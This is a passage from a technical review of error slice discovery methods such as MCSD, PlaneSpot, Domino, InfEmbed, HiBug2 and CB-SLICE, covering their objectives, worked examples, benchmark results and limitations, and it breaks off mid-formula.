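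This suggests letting a person look at the plane directly. Plumb and colleagues tried this with networks trained in the ordinary way on real photographs. An earlier study had concluded that an ImageNet network recognises a tench, a kind of fish, by the hands of the person holding it. On the plane, the network appeared to do about as well on photographs of tench in a net as on those with people, and worse on tench underwater. To check, Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new pictures of each kind from the web. The network recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. It did worst on tench underwater, as expected, but the difference comes from only a few errors.

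Other known weaknesses were also visible, but not always as groups that a clustering algorithm would return. Frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers. Ties worn by cats formed a group apart from other ties without people, so a developer would have to combine several groups to arrive at the general description, "ties without people". One known weakness, on tiger cats, did not show up at all. In most of these cases the researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes the task easier.

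### Do mislabelled groups resemble natural error slices?

Few real datasets have a group in which every label is wrong, but Plumb and colleagues mislabelled every image in a slice because the alternatives did not reliably produce error slices. They tested these alternatives on 50 sets of shapes. When they mislabelled each image in the slice with a probability of 50%, the network learned the intended slices in 36 of the 50 sets. With a probability of 30%, it did so in only 5. When they left the slice out of the training data, the network never did significantly worse on it. The training data still contained every feature in other combinations, and the network could evidently handle a new one.

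The choice probably favours methods that use the classifier's own features. A network has to represent the exact combination of speckles, orange striped squares and text to misclassify only the images that have all of them. Such features had done badly on the rare and noisy-label slices of Eyuboglu and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues compared four methods on that benchmark, PlaneSpot usually came last.

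Strong signals make other tests easier as well. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a method separated all combinations of two artifacts planted in the images, but the artifacts were designed to affect the classifier strongly. Gannamaneni and colleagues did not train a model for their synthetic test. They generated a table of 200,000 rows and wrote the errors directly into one column, so they knew which slices were weak. Such a test can measure how well a search works when attribute labels are unreliable, but it uses no embeddings.

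Zhang's team started from natural errors instead. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on more than 12,000 photographs. Three experts studied the mistakes and defined 42 kinds of error, such as mistaking a dumpster for a truck. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to these definitions. The team then replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so no unknown errors remained.

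FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 28% on this benchmark, compared with 100% on Waterbirds and 90% on CelebA in the same paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FACTS, because the team had to adapt it by counting a whole photograph as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong. The benchmark also contains only errors that the experts could recognise and describe. Any natural error slice they overlooked would have disappeared when the team corrected the remaining predictions.

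## Manifold compactness: making coherence part of the objective

GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot all rely on the assumption that inputs with nearby embeddings are alike, and none of them treats coherence as a separate quantity to maximise. Yu and colleagues' method, Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD), measures coherence and maximises it together with the loss. They released it in January 2025 and published it at AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, in 2026.

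### Counting links between neighbours

A *manifold* is a surface, possibly curved, inside a space with more dimensions. Researchers commonly assume that photographs and other complex data occupy only a thin surface of this kind. Straight-line distance can then be misleading, because two points that are close in the larger space may be far apart along the surface. Neighbouring turns of a coiled rope touch, for example, but an ant walking along the rope has a long way to go from one to the next.

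MCSD approximates the surface with a network that links each example to its *k* nearest neighbours in the embedding. *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if example *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of example *i*, and 0 otherwise. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in precision-at-*k*.) A link need not be mutual. For example, an outlier has *k* nearest neighbours, but it may not be among the nearest neighbours of any of them.

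The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the average number of links that its members have to one another:

(1 ÷ size of slice) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ, with *i* and *j* both in the slice.

The highest possible value is *k*, which a slice reaches when all its members' nearest neighbours also belong to it.

### The objective

MCSD gives each example a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1. With *l*ᵢ as the loss on example *i*, it looks for the weights that maximise

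Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ≤ α*n*,

where *n* is the number of examples and α is the largest share of the data that the slice may contain. The first sum is the slice's total loss. The second counts the links with both ends in the slice, and λ sets how many units of loss each link is worth. MCSD then sorts the examples by weight and returns the top α*n*.

Losses are never negative, so extra weight never lowers the score, and MCSD can always use the full allowance. The user therefore sets the size of the slice, as with Spotlight's *S*. If the real error slice is smaller, MCSD fills the rest of the slice with other examples.

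Domino and PlaneSpot need a classifier's predicted probabilities, but MCSD needs only the loss on each example, so it also works for tasks such as object detection. To find a second slice, MCSD removes the first from the data and runs again.

### An example with nine points

Suppose that the embedding is a single number and the data consist of nine examples:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
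|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The model makes two bad mistakes, at positions 1 and 9, each surrounded by examples that it handles well. In the middle is a group of three on which it does moderately badly. With *k* = 2, every point's two nearest neighbours are the other two points in its own group, so each group has six links and no links run between groups. For a slice of three points, the main candidates are:

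| Selection | Total loss | Links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1, 9 and 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Positions 0, 1 and 9 | 6.1 | 2 | 6.1 + 2λ |
| The middle group | 4.2 | 6 | 4.2 + 6λ |
| The left or the right group | 3.2 | 6 | 3.2 + 6λ |

Sorting by loss gives the first selection, which contains two isolated errors and a point from the middle. The middle group scores higher than this selection when 4.2 + 6λ > 7.5, or λ > 0.55. The second selection does not score highest at any λ.

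The threshold depends on the scale of the losses. If every loss were twice as high, λ would have to exceed 1.1. Computing log loss with base-2 instead of natural logarithms would raise the threshold to 0.79. A value of λ that works for one model may therefore give coherence too much or too little weight for another, such as one that is more confident when it is wrong.

Spotlight also picks the middle group here if its minimum total weight *S* is 2.9. A ball around the middle group has a weighted average loss of about 1.40, while one centred on the error at position 1 has to include that error's low-loss neighbours and reaches only about 1.11. The example shows how MCSD improves on sorting by loss, but it gives no reason to prefer MCSD to Spotlight. MCSD could have an advantage on long, curved slices, which can have as many internal links as round ones but do not fit well in a ball.

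Links also don't record how far apart two points are, so the left and middle groups both have the maximum compactness of 2, even though the left group is ten times as spread out.

### Rewarding links inside is the same as penalising links outside

A coherent slice should also stand apart from the rest of the data. Yu and colleagues prove that the objective already takes this into account. Each example has exactly *k* outgoing links, so for a slice with total weight α*n*,

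links that stay inside + links that lead outside = *k*α*n*.

The right-hand side is fixed, so a slice that gains an internal link must lose an external one. Rewarding internal links with weight λ₁ and penalising external ones with weight λ₂ therefore gives the same solution as MCSD's objective with λ = λ₁ + λ₂. In the nine-point example the total is 2 × 3 = 6, and all six links are internal for the middle group and external for the first selection.

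This notion of separation counts links from members of the slice to outsiders, but not links in the other direction. A slice can therefore have perfect compactness even when its members are among the nearest neighbours of many examples outside it.

### Can a weight of one half win?

A user wants a definite list of examples, so the best weights should all be 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues offer a proof that such a solution exists if the examples can be ordered so that no two consecutive ones are linked. They expect this assumption to hold in practice because each example is linked to only a few others.

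The nine points satisfy the assumption, since one can alternate between the groups: 0, 5.0, 8, 1, 5.1, 9 and so on. The conclusion is nevertheless false for them. With λ at 0.5, the best all-or-nothing selection scores 7.5. Full weight on positions 1 and 9 and half weight on each of 5.0 and 5.1 scores

3.0 + 3.0 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 × (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.75.

Moving weight between two consecutive examples in the ordering changes the score at a constant rate, because the examples are not linked. According to the proof, this rate must be zero, since otherwise moving weight one way or the other would improve on the best solution. But this holds only if weight can move both ways. If one of the two examples has a weight of 0, it can only receive weight, and the transfer may lower the score.

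A weaker version of the result still holds. If two unlinked examples both have fractional weights, shifting weight between them in one direction or the other will bring one of them to 0 or 1 without worsening the objective. Repeating this step leaves fractional weights only on examples that are all linked to one another. Since each example has only *k* outgoing links, there can be at most 2*k* + 1 of these, or 21 for *k* = 10, the value Yu and colleagues use. Their slices on CelebA contain roughly 150 to 170 photographs, so the flaw probably has little effect there. In the nine-point example, it delays the switch to the middle group until λ reaches about 0.60.

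The flaw also has a known remedy, which is to give every point a strong enough link to itself. If all losses were equal, MCSD would have to choose a fixed number of points, *k*, with as many links among them as possible. This is the densest *k*-subgraph problem. In *On Densest k-Subgraph Mining and Diagonal Loading*, Lu, Sidiropoulos and Konar (2024) prove that fractional weights cannot beat the best all-or-nothing choice if every self-link has a strength of at least 1. With weaker self-links, the guarantee fails for some sizes. *The Vertex-Attribute-Constrained Densest k-Subgraph Problem* (2025) extends the condition to links of different strengths, where each self-link must be at least as strong as the strongest link between two points.

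MCSD has no self-links, which in its notation would add the term λ Σ *w*ᵢ² to the objective. This term is the same for every all-or-nothing selection of a given size, so adding it would not change which of them is best. In the example with λ at 0.5, it raises both the mixed solution and the best all-or-nothing selection to exactly 9.0, so the mixed solution no longer has an advantage.

### Finding the best solution

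MCSD's objective is not convex, so a solution that no small change can improve may not be the best one. In the nine-point example with λ at 1, the left group scores 9.2 and the middle group 10.2. An algorithm that starts from the left group and shifts weight little by little will stay there. Taking a little weight from position 0 lowers the score by 4.1 per unit, because it also weakens that point's links, while adding that weight anywhere else raises the score by at most 3.0 per unit.

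The densest *k*-subgraph problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Lu and colleagues add that even good approximations are hard to find. The problem may be easier when restricted to nearest-neighbour graphs.

Yu and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, for the search. MCSD took 171 seconds on 16,811 photographs, including 13.5 seconds to build the graph. It was the slowest of the four methods they timed, taking nearly twice as long as Spotlight and more than six times as long as Domino. This is acceptable for a check that a developer runs occasionally. For larger datasets, Yu and colleagues suggest using a sample.

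### Results on dcbench

MCSD returns a list of validation examples and not a slicing function, but dcbench, the public collection of models with known error slices, requires methods to find slices in new data. Yu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to recognise the selected examples from their embeddings, and use its output to rank the test images. They kept λ at 1 throughout. These are the results for precision-at-10, in per cent, with manifold compactness in brackets:

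| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 (4.78) | 28.7 (2.67) | 43.2 (4.20) |
| Domino | 36.2 (4.14) | 52.5 (4.06) | 51.7 (5.53) |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 (2.93) | 18.1 (1.59) | 29.4 (3.30) |
| MCSD | 47.4 (6.22) | 61.1 (7.81) | 60.6 (8.71) |

MCSD was 9 to 11 points ahead of Domino on every type of slice. It also led on precision-at-25 and on average precision, which summarises precision at many cut-offs. Its lead on rare slices was larger in average precision, at 52.4% against 37.7%, so the advantage does not depend only on the ten top-ranked images.

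The extra network may have contributed to these scores, because the other methods rank test images in their own ways. But it can't replace the coherence term. When Yu and colleagues set λ to 0 on the blond faces in CelebA, so that the network learned from the photographs with the highest loss, the resulting test slice had a compactness of 2.94, compared with 8.09 when λ was 2.

### Slices in faces, X-rays, street scenes and comments

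The other experiments used models trained normally, without planted errors. Yu and colleagues searched each class separately and looked at random samples from the slices. The next table gives accuracy in per cent. For BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, it gives average precision, a standard score for object detectors that reflects both missed objects and false alarms.

| Data and class | Whole class | MCSD slice | Spotlight slice | What the MCSD examples shared |
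|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | 76.4 | 33.8 | 26.3 | Men |
| CelebA, not blond | 98.2 | 75.7 | 65.9 | Women in vintage-style pictures |
| CheXpert, ill | 45.5 | 31.5 | 19.5 | Frontal X-rays |
| CheXpert, healthy | 91.0 | 63.3 | 64.9 | X-rays taken from the left side |
| BDD100K, pedestrians | 71.4 | 53.8 | 57.3 | Night |
| BDD100K, traffic lights | 69.2 | 57.3 | 46.3 | Night |
| CivilComments, toxic | 61.2 | 25.2 | 48.6 | Support for minority groups |
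| CivilComments, not toxic | 90.9 | 60.8 | 91.0 | – |

MCSD's clearest success was finding the blond men, a known error slice of this dataset, without using the labels for sex. Domino's slice also contained mostly men, but was less consistent. After the first slice was removed, a second run of MCSD on the blond faces returned women in vintage-style pictures. Yu and colleagues also used the slices to choose extra training images, which improved worst-group accuracy.

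In four of the eight classes, the model performed worse on Spotlight's slice than on MCSD's. Yu and colleagues accept this because they want a slice to be clearly worse than average and, beyond that, as coherent as possible. A developer looking for the most serious failure might prefer the lower-performing slice.

Some descriptions are less informative than others. Most chest X-rays are frontal, so "frontal" describes far more images than the slice contains and gives a developer little to investigate. The embeddings may be partly responsible. Yu and colleagues used CLIP for the X-rays rather than a specialised model like those Eyuboglu and colleagues trained, and a model trained on web pictures can be expected to pick up a coarse property such as the direction of view. On this dataset, Spotlight and PlaneSpot also returned some coherent slices.

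In CivilComments, the model has to decide whether online comments are toxic. To describe the slice of toxic comments, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten random toxic comments, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT described the slice as detailed historical and ethical discussion that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments, agreed that most were positive about minorities, and concluded that the model tends to overlook toxicity in such comments. But at least two of the ten printed examples fit poorly, as one mocks the intelligence of a leader of "libs" and another defends shunning people who want apostates from Islam killed. Ten comments are also very few to support a conclusion about what the model has learned.

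### The effects of λ, α and *k*

Yu and colleagues varied the three settings on the blond faces. As λ rose from 0 to 3, accuracy on the test slice first fell and then climbed:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 27.8 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 39.9 | 45.1 |
| Compactness | 2.94 | 3.36 | 3.71 | 4.85 | 7.14 | 8.09 | 7.93 | 7.99 |

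Giving coherence a little weight leads to a slice with more errors than sorting by loss does, probably because the slice has to carry over to new photographs. A network can learn to recognise a group of similar faces more easily than a mixture of unrelated errors.

At higher values of λ, coherence outweighs loss. With λ at 2, a single link adds as much to the objective as the loss on a photograph when the model gives the correct label a probability of only 13.5%. With *k* at 10, a photograph whose neighbours are all in the slice has ten links, so MCSD will include many correctly classified photographs to complete a tightly linked group.

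For the case studies, Yu and colleagues chose λ by splitting the validation data in half. They searched for a slice in one half and applied the resulting slicing function to the other. They kept the λ that gave the highest compactness there, provided accuracy was at least 15 points below average for image classifiers or 10 points for the object detector. This procedure needs no known error slices, so it is more practical than tuning a method on models whose weaknesses are known. It also favours high values of λ. On the blond faces, accuracy was lowest at λ = 0.8, but the case study used 2.

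There is no such procedure for choosing the slice size α. Yu and colleagues set it from experience, at 5% for validation sets with fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones. On the blond faces, accuracy was 19.2% for a slice of 1%, 33.8% for 5% and 67.7% for 30%, which is not far below the 76.4% for the whole class. A slice of 0.5%, about 15 photographs, did poorly on both measures, with an accuracy of 46.2% and a compactness of 1.00.

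Increasing *k* from 3 to 15 raised accuracy from 21.1% to 42.1%, but accuracy then fell to 34.2% at *k* = 100. Part of the initial rise may come from a larger coherence term rather than a graph that better approximates the data. Each example has more links when *k* is larger, so the coherence term grows while λ stays the same. Anyone who changes *k* should therefore adjust λ too.

### Is compactness a good measure of coherence?

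MCSD had the highest compactness on all three types of slice in dcbench and in all eight classes of the case studies. This is weak evidence that its slices are more coherent, because MCSD is the only method compared that maximises compactness. The results mainly show that the optimisation works and generalises to new data. The precision scores are better evidence because they are based on labels that MCSD did not use.

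Yu and colleagues propose using compactness to evaluate any slice discovery method when no ground-truth slices are available. They point out that ranking the four methods by compactness gave the same order as ranking them by precision on rare and noisy-label slices, and that only Domino and Spotlight changed places on correlation slices. Without MCSD, however, only three methods remain, and two unrelated rankings of three methods agree one time in six. A more demanding test would check whether individual slices with higher compactness also have higher precision.

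They also compared compactness with variance, a measure of how widely the embeddings are spread. They divided CelebA by hair colour, by sex and by both, expecting more narrowly defined groups to be more coherent. Compactness rose with each added condition, from 0.07 for all faces to 0.35 for blond faces and 3.19 for blond men. Variance should have fallen but sometimes rose, as it did from 36.2 for blond faces to 39.6 for blond men. But adding a condition doesn't necessarily make a group more alike in other respects, and blond men may really look more varied than blond people in general.

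The rise in compactness also owes much to the size of the groups. To compare groups of different sizes, Yu and colleagues drew 150 members at random from each, repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Most of a member's neighbours in a large group are then missing from the sample. If the graph covered the 19,867 validation photographs, 3,056 of them blond, the blond faces could score at most

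10 × 149 ÷ 3,055 = 0.49,

even if every link stayed within the group. Their score of 0.35 implies that about 70% of the links did. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond faces in the training set. If the share in the validation set was similar, their highest possible score was about 8, and 3.19 implies that only about 40% of their links stayed within the group. They scored nine times as high as blond faces in general because there are so few of them.

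Without such sampling, size distorts the score in the opposite direction. The whole dataset always has a compactness of *k*, the maximum, because every link stays inside it. A randomly chosen slice with a share α of the data has a compactness of about *k*α, which for *k* = 10 is 0.5 at 5% and 3 at 30%. MCSD's blond slices scored 8.09 at 5%, about 16 times the chance level, and 7.54 at 30%, only about 2.5 times the chance level. When comparing methods, Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all the slices the same size.

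High compactness does not rule out a merged slice either. If the slice in the nine-point example can hold six points and λ is large, MCSD returns the middle group together with the left or the right one. All 12 links stay inside the slice, so its compactness is 2, the maximum, even though it consists of two separate groups. Merging was a common cause of failure in the SpotCheck experiments. Yu and colleagues did not test MCSD on SpotCheck, so they do not measure how often it merges slices.

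### Why PlaneSpot came first in one comparison and last in another

PlaneSpot did best on both SpotCheck and COCO but came last on all three types of slice in dcbench. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One possible reason for PlaneSpot's low scores is the embedding. Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot to use the classifier's own features, but Yu and colleagues report using CLIP embeddings for the slice discovery methods in their main experiments on images, so the poor performance of classifier features on rare and noisy-label slices can't explain the scores. CLIP is a reasonable choice for photographs, and Domino did much better with it. However, PlaneSpot reduces the embedding to two dimensions, while Domino keeps 128. Two dimensions may be enough to capture the main differences in a classifier's features, which mostly describe what matters for its task.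 CLIP's embeddings describe much more of a picture, so the reduction may remove the property that defines the error slice.

SpotCheck and dcbench also differ in how often the model is wrong within an error slice. PlaneSpot relies heavily on the classifier's confidence in the correct class, which worked well on SpotCheck's networks because they were wrong on almost every image in an error slice. In dcbench, a model may be only 10 points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere. It can then classify most images in the slice correctly, which makes confidence a much weaker signal.

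The two comparisons also reward different things. SpotCheck gives a method credit for covering an error slice, even in several pieces, whereas Yu and colleagues score the top-ranked examples from the single worst slice each method returns. A method that splits an error slice into pieces, or lists it second, can do well on SpotCheck and badly on Yu and colleagues' test.

There was already a hint of the reversal in Plumb and colleagues' results, where Domino beat PlaneSpot on COCO models with a single broad error slice. Scoring only the worst slice in each dcbench setting resembles that case, since the worst slice is usually defined by a simple attribute or subclass.

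Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two benchmarks. An easy first step would be to run PlaneSpot on the classifiers' own features, which dcbench supplies, to show how much the embedding matters. PlaneSpot, Domino and MCSD each came first in the paper that introduced them. Researchers know their own method best and tend to test it under the conditions they designed it for. A developer should give more weight to a comparison whose models and errors resemble their own than to a method's average rank.

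### Closeness in an embedding is not meaning

Compactness measures whether the members of a slice are neighbours in a particular embedding, so the same slice can score high in one embedding and low in another. Yu and colleagues repeated the CelebA search with two other embedding networks, one from CLIP and one trained on ImageNet labels. Accuracy on the blond slices changed little, at 29.3% and 32.8% compared with 33.8% originally, and the sampled images again looked coherent. This is reassuring for photographs of faces, where all three networks can be expected to represent obvious features such as sex, but less so for properties that the embedding does not represent. If CLIP does not represent chest drains, for example, X-rays without drains will be scattered over the graph whatever the value of λ.

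Neighbours may also have errors with different causes. Two night-time street scenes may be close together in CLIP's embedding even though the detector missed a pedestrian in one because of the darkness and in the other because a parked car hid most of the pedestrian's body. The two scenes are coherent as measured by compactness, but not under the definition used by Wang and colleagues, which requires the errors in a slice to have the same reason.

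## InfEmbed and CB-SLICE: grouping errors by a shared reason

Wang and colleagues built InfEmbed around that definition of coherence and presented it at NeurIPS in 2023. Their example is a hip-fracture detector that is moved from one hospital to another. Some of its errors may come from relying on a signal left by the first hospital's scanner, and others from a poorly represented group of patients. The two kinds of error need different remedies, so they belong in different slices even if the X-rays look alike.

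Wang and colleagues make the definition measurable by treating two errors as having the same reason if the same training examples pushed the model towards both.

### Estimating the influence of a training example

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the loss on a test example changes. Doing this for every training example would take one retraining per example. *Influence functions*, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the change from the trained model, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) introduced them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

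Training ends, ideally, at the parameters with the lowest average loss. Each training example pulls the parameters in some direction, and at this point the pulls cancel out. An example's pull depends on its *gradient*, ∇ℓ, a list of how fast its loss changes as each parameter changes. Removing the example upsets the balance, and the parameters settle somewhere else. How far they move depends on how steeply the average loss curves upwards around the old position. The *Hessian*, *H*, is the table of second derivatives that records this curvature. When training example *z*′ is removed from a set of *n*, the estimated change in the loss on test example *z* is

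(1 ÷ *n*) × ∇ℓ(*z*′) · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*).

InfEmbed uses the part after the multiplication sign as the influence of *z*′ on *z*. A training example with a negative influence is harmful, since removing it would lower the loss.

For example, suppose that the model is a single number, the average of 100 training values, and that the loss is half the squared error. The average is 5, and one of the training values is 25. The gradient for any value *y* is 5 − *y*, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 3, the influence of the 25 is (−20) × 2 = −40, so removing it should lower the loss by 40/100, or 0.40. Recalculating the average without it gives 4.80, which lowers the loss by 0.38. The 25 therefore harms this prediction, but it helps the prediction for a test value of 6, where its influence is +20. Removing it should raise that loss by 0.20, and the true rise is 0.22.

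Papers use different sign conventions for influence. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a training example a positive score if removing it would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. When that prediction is wrong, such an example supports the error and would usually have a negative influence in InfEmbed.

### Influence embeddings and K-means

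Wang and colleagues define a test example's *influence explanation* as the list of every training example's influence on it. They want slices whose members have similar explanations, but each explanation is as long as the training set, so they compress it into an *influence embedding*, usually of 100 numbers.

The compression starts from an approximation of the Hessian that keeps only the 100 directions in which the average loss curves most strongly. For each example, InfEmbed computes the gradient, measures its component along each direction, and divides each component by the square root of the curvature in that direction to get the example's embedding. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding approximates the influence of the training example on the test example.

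Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two examples' influence explanations is at most a constant times the squared distance between their embeddings. Examples with nearby embeddings therefore have similar explanations. But examples with similar explanations may have distant embeddings, so K-means, which InfEmbed uses to cluster the embeddings, may separate examples that the model gets wrong for the same reason.

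The approximation also has a drawback that the proof does not cover. Koh and Liang explain that a training example has more influence if its gradient points in a direction where the loss on other training examples hardly changes. InfEmbed's approximation leaves out these directions.

A simplified case shows why the clusters tend to contain errors of one type. If InfEmbed considers only the network's last layer and ignores the curvature, the similarity of two examples is

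(*y*₁ − *p*₁) · (*y*₂ − *p*₂) × (*x*₁ · *x*₂),

where *x* is the example's last-layer features, *p* the list of predicted probabilities and *y* the correct answer as a list of zeros and a single one. Take two sidewinders, a kind of snake, that a network classifies as horned vipers with 90% probability and as sidewinders with 10%. For both, *y* − *p* is 0.9 for sidewinder and −0.9 for horned viper, and the dot product is 1.62. A horned viper mistaken for a sidewinder with the same confidence gives −1.62 with either of them, and a sidewinder classified correctly with 90% probability gives only 0.18. Confident errors of the same type therefore attract one another, provided that the images also have similar features. Domino needs a hand-set weight, γ, to produce this effect.

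K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters. In a variant called InfEmbed-Rule, the user instead sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size for clusters, such as 40% and 25 examples. The method splits the data into three clusters, keeps any that meet both limits, and splits the others again until they become too small.

### Slice opponents

For each slice, InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most harmed the model's performance on that slice. Wang and colleagues call these *slice opponents*. To find them, InfEmbed sums the influence embeddings of the slice's members and takes the dot product of that sum with each training example's embedding. The opponents are the training examples with the most negative dot products.

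On ImageNet, InfEmbed-Rule returned 25 slices for a ResNet-18. Together they contained 954 images, on which the network's accuracy was 34.9%. In one slice, the network mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were images of horned vipers. Another slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. All the opponents shown for it contained a clock hand, which is thin and dark like the snake. Few people would have thought to group these errors, and a method that groups images by subject probably would not group them either.

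However, Wang and colleagues drew the ImageNet opponents from the test images, which they treated as training data. They consider this acceptable because the two sets come from the same distribution. The network therefore never trained on the opponents shown, which only resemble images that may have misled it.

A more direct test used X-rays that a network had to sort into five stages of bone age. The researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty class and left the test images unchanged. The network's worst slice consisted mostly of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of the slice's opponents were training images with the added mark. Someone looking through those opponents would probably notice a stripe. But every mid-puberty training image had the mark, so the opponents alone could not show whether the mark or some other property of that class caused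 the errors.

The news example is less convincing. A language model sorted 7,600 articles into four categories and got 475 wrong. Nine slices contained 92% of these errors. One consisted of 45 business articles classified as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Errors of this type made up about a tenth of the total, so the slice contained nearly all of them. A developer could have found it by sorting the errors by label and prediction. Another slice contained technology articles classified as business. Many were about the profits or products of companies such as Intel and Google, so the labels may be wrong.

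InfEmbed gives training examples as the reason for a group of errors, and the user has to work out what about those examples caused the errors. Wang and colleagues state this as a limitation. For 107 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, they note that a layperson may not see how the clusters differ, and they used the dataset's other disease labels to explain the clusters.

### Would removing the opponents correct the errors?

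Deleting the opponents and retraining may not have the effect that the influence estimates predict. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the effect of retraining for logistic regression, which has a single best solution. Neural networks have many solutions, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the match is often poor.

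They trace most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three differences. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, whereas influence functions describe small changes around the existing ones. The influence calculation normally includes a damping term, which in effect penalises moving far from those parameters. Training also often stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer. The remaining errors, from treating the effect as linear and solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

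Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the network would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions much the same. These estimates are still useful for finding mislabelled or influential examples. They also support InfEmbed's grouping of errors by what the present network has learned, but give less reason to expect that deleting the opponents and retraining, which Wang and colleagues did not try, would remove the errors.

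### InfEmbed's benchmark results

On dcbench, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine comparisons. These are its scores in per cent, with Domino's in brackets:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 65 (40) | 55 (45) | 67 (60) |
| Chest X-rays | 57 (39) | 62 (60) | 73 (58) |
| EEGs | 64 (60) | 65 (55) | 81 (90) |

The largest gain was on rare slices in photographs, where clustering on a classifier's own features had worked poorly in earlier experiments. InfEmbed also relies on the classifier alone, but the gradients it uses reflect the error as well as the features. The comparison does not show whether the gain comes from the error or the features.

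InfEmbed's lead over PlaneSpot on SpotCheck is weaker evidence. InfEmbed also made more false discoveries, and its discovery rate has a reported uncertainty of 9 points, which is larger than the lead. Wang and colleagues used only four variable features, compared with six to eight in the original test. Their figures for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to the original ones, which suggests they copied them instead of running the methods on the simpler images. The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference, with discovery rates of 91% for K-means and 92% and 89% for two alternatives.

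InfEmbed needs the model's parameters and training data, so it does not work on a model available only through an online interface. It also cannot find errors that are absent from the validation data.

### HiBug2: combinations of tags

HiBug2 (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each slice in words instead of showing training examples. GPT, OpenAI's language model, lists attributes, such as "background clutter", and possible tags for each, such as "high". HiBug2 gets some attributes by asking GPT how pairs of images differ and others by asking which features might make two classes hard to tell apart. GPT then tags every image, and HiBug2 searches combinations of tags much as SliceLine searches the columns of a table. Skipping combinations with fewer than ten images made the search about 115 times faster than checking every combination of three attributes, and 510 times faster with four.

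An error slice here is a combination of attributes on which the model scores at least 20 percentage points below its overall result. On five ImageNet classes of bear, including teddy bears, roughly 500 slices were found for CLIP and 1,086 for a ResNet-18. One of the ResNet-18's slices contained white teddy bears holding nothing, which the network tended to confuse with polar bears.

Chen and colleagues expect occasional tagging mistakes to do little harm because a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average. This is true of large slices, but in a slice of ten images, one wrongly tagged image can change the accuracy by 10 points, half the margin that defines an error slice.

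HiBug2 also proposes slices that the validation data do not contain. It either replaces one tag in a known error slice with a similar one or asks GPT to suggest difficult combinations of tags. The classifier performed 7.6% worse than overall on slices with replaced tags and 18.4% worse on those GPT suggested. An object detector performed 64.6% and 18.0% worse, respectively. This partly addresses InfEmbed's limitation, although someone still has to find images that fit the descriptions.

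The slices were moderately useful for choosing new training data. Adding about 500 images from the worst slices raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%, so most of the improvement came from having more data.

A description such as "white, not holding an item" identifies a group in which errors are common. The user still has to check whether the model responds to any of these attributes, because the tags come from GPT and are not used in the model's predictions.

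### How CB-SLICE builds slices from concepts

CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in May 2026, removes this separation by using a different kind of classifier, called a *concept bottleneck model*. The first part of the model predicts from the image whether each concept on a list is present, such as "black bill" or "forest". The second part predicts the class from those concept predictions alone. One can therefore change a concept prediction, for example from "medium size" to "not medium size", and see whether the predicted class changes.

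Someone has to supply the list of concepts and label the training images. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used four types of background and 112 attributes from an existing set of bird annotations. For CelebA, they used 39 of the dataset's 40 attributes and had the model predict the remaining one, the person's sex. For MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, they used an existing list of concepts and had CLIP label the images. They also made MNIST-Sum, a dataset in which the model adds two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits and the colour red.

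The concept list always included the attribute behind a known error slice, such as the background or blond hair. The experiments therefore show how well CB-SLICE works when someone has already thought of the right concept. In MetaShift, the concepts also depend on CLIP, although Konforti and colleagues criticise other methods for relying on an outside model to explain errors.

CB-SLICE considers only the validation images that the model got wrong. Its first step is to select the concepts that affect these predictions most. If *c* is the model's probability that a concept is present, the concept's score for one image is

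(1 − *c*) × *D*₀ + *c* × *D*₁,

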